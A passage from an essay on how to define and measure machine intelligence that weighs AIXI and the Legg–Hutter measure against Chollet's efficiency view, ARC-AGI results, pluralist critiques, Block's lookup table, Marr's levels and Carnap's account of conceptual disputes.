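The measure already penalises slow learning, which the fourth premise leaves out. Suppose an environment gives no reward until the agent has mastered a task, and 1 per step after that, with a discount factor of 0.99. On a scale from 0 to 1, an agent that needs 10 steps to learn gets about 0.90, one that needs 100 steps gets about 0.37, and one with the skill built in gets 1. However, the measure gives the same value to an agent that learns instantly and one that never had to learn, and Chollet and Legg do disagree on this point.

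Chollet's approach has its own difficulty, because efficiency is always relative to some resource. In ARC-AGI, a system sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on a set of 100 such tasks, at an estimated cost of $346,000, or about $3,500 per task. Pfister and Jud deny that this was intelligence. They argue that o3 tried vast numbers of combinations of known operations, which works because the examples let a system check each rule before it answers, something most problems in the world don't allow.

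Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, reports that a later system, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 98% at $0.52 per task. This is a large gain in intelligence if efficiency means money spent on each answer, but if efficiency also includes everything the model saw in training, nobody outside Google can tell whether it is a gain. Pfister and Jud leave open how to weigh efficiency against the variety of goals and worlds an agent can handle, and they report Chollet's view that many ways of measuring intelligence may be valid. Chollet's account therefore needs a choice comparable to the choice of a reference machine.

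AIXI's rank also depends on which resource is counted. It uses data very efficiently on average under the universal prior, but no agent could use computing time less efficiently.

### Pluralists: many intelligences, no common scale

Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, describe two opposing views without presenting them as the only options. Realists believe that a single universal process underlies all intelligence, that science can discover it, and that we can rank systems by how well they approximate it. Oldenburg and colleagues use AIXI as an example of realism. Pluralists deny all three claims. Their case against AIXI looks like this:

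1. Different creatures act successfully through different processes, each of which suits a particular body and environment.
2. What counts as a problem, and as solving it, also depends on the creature and its environment.
3. There is therefore no common scale for comparing their intelligence.
4. AIXI is the best agent only on such a scale.
5. Therefore AIXI is not a theory of intelligence in general.

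Desert ants find their way home by keeping track of how far and in which direction they have walked. This works on featureless ground but would fail badly in a forest, where obstacles force detours and landmarks are more useful. Pluralists conclude that different ways of navigating suit different places and that none is best overall.

The example doesn't conflict with the mathematics of AIXI. An optimal policy can do different things in different environments, so a single agent could keep track of its steps in the desert and use landmarks in the forest. The theorem that some policy has the highest average reward also doesn't imply that ants, birds and people run the same algorithm, so someone can accept the theorem and reject realism about animals.

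The second premise is a more serious challenge. Realists reply to the ant example that ants and people both solve the problem of planning a path under uncertainty and differ only in how they implement the solution. Pluralists answer that "path planning" is a human analyst's description, and that the ant has no such problem. To include an ant in the Legg–Hutter measure, someone has to decide what its reward is and how much weight to give its desert relative to a chessboard. Leike and Hutter's results support the pluralists by showing that the choice of reference machine can reverse a ranking, so the common scale the measure provides depends on a human choice.

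One objection to pluralism is that if every strategy that suits its environment counts as intelligence, every surviving species is intelligent. Oldenburg and colleagues point out that the word then no longer distinguishes anything. The realists' scale can also give strange results. Legg wonders whether people would score much higher than some machine-learning algorithms, since much of the human brain is specialised for the information that human senses provide. He writes that this is difficult to know without experiments.

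Realists sometimes appeal to physics, which has universal laws even though complicated phenomena emerge from them. Pluralists reply that the analogy assumes intelligence has universal building blocks, which they deny.

### Success without a mechanism

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a perfectly sensible conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. If good conversation were enough for intelligence, the table would be intelligent, which seems absurd. His example supports a general objection to defining intelligence by results:

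1. To explain why a system is intelligent, one has to describe how it produces its behaviour.
2. AIXI and the Legg–Hutter measure define intelligence only through actions, responses and rewards.
3. A lookup table and a reasoning system can behave in exactly the same way.
4. Therefore the theory does not explain intelligence.

Legg calls his approach "unabashedly functional" and accepts the second and third premises. He would count the table as intelligent if it succeeded across a wide range of environments. He gives a similar answer to John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules. Legg argues that understanding is irrelevant to his purpose unless it measurably affects performance, in which case his measure partly captures it. He says the same about consciousness, creativity and emotion.

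These replies defend the definition but don't show that it explains anything. To show that, a defender has to challenge the first premise with an explanation that doesn't mention a mechanism, and one of Legg's examples provides one. An agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest for a small reward, or climb for no reward and collect a larger one on the way down. Over two steps, climbing yields more than five times as much reward as resting, but an agent that considers only its next reward will climb only by accident. The example explains why foresight is useful to any agent in such an environment, whatever the agent is made of, but not how a particular child or program looks ahead.

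Planning is part of AIXI's definition, but Hutter also expects logical reasoning, creativity and other traits to emerge because they help an agent collect reward. He admits that most of these claims still need to be examined. To make them plausible, he points out that the simple formula *z* → *z*² + *c* produces endlessly intricate fractals. We can see the fractals by running the formula, but we can't run AIXI to check whether it is creative, so each trait needs its own proof.

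### Marr's levels and the word "theory"

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can understand a machine or a brain, and illustrated them with a cash register. The top level is what the machine computes and why. A cash register adds prices, and addition is suitable because the order of the items shouldn't affect the bill. The middle level is the algorithm, such as adding digits from the right and carrying. The bottom level is the physical parts, which may be gears or transistors.

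AIXI belongs almost entirely to the top level. Marr's name for that level was "computational theory", so in his vocabulary a precise account of what an intelligent agent should compute can be a theory, even if it includes no algorithm. Block's objection is about the middle level. Both sides can agree about what the mathematics leaves out and still use the word "theory" differently. The other disputes also combine a question that proofs or experiments could answer with a question about words:

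| Dispute | Question of fact | Question about words |
|---|---|---|
| Wang's scarcity | Does a given design behave more like AIXI as its resources grow? | Must an intelligent system be short of resources? |
| Chollet's efficiency | How much data and computation does a system need to learn a new task? | Is a built-in skill part of intelligence? |
| Pluralism | Do different animals navigate with the same algorithm? | Can one weighted average be called intelligence? |
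| Missing mechanism | Does a trained network compute something close to a Bayesian prediction? | Can a theory consist of a goal without an algorithm? |

Questions about words still have better and worse answers. Carnap's example was "fish", which once included whales. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept because it let them state more general facts about animals. Legg expects something similar for "intelligence", and compares it to "energy", which has a precise meaning in physics that differs from its everyday meaning. He also recalls the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who accepted that aeroplanes moved through the air at great speed but would not call it flying.

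Carnap also warned that people may use one word for two concepts. He thought disputes about probability had lasted so long because some people meant how strongly evidence supports a claim and others meant how often something happens in the long run. Similarly, Hutter may be describing the best possible behaviour while Wang describes the good use of limited means. In an abstract for *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang calls the existing definitions of AI incompatible but says each has its own theoretical and practical value. Chen resists such a split because he wants "more intelligent" to mean the same thing for people and machines. He proposes defining intelligence as the ability to predict accurately and to benefit from the predictions.

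Marr's scheme doesn't settle the matter in Hutter's favour, because Marr expected a computational theory to explain why a computation suits the actual world. His own theory of how the brain judges depth from two eyes relied on the facts that each point on a surface is in one place at a time and that most surfaces are fairly smooth. AIXI's corresponding assumptions are only that the environment is computable and that simpler environments are more probable. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems that have to be useful in ours. But they warn that strictly limiting the measure to tasks of present or future human interest would invalidate many of AIXI's optimality guarantees.
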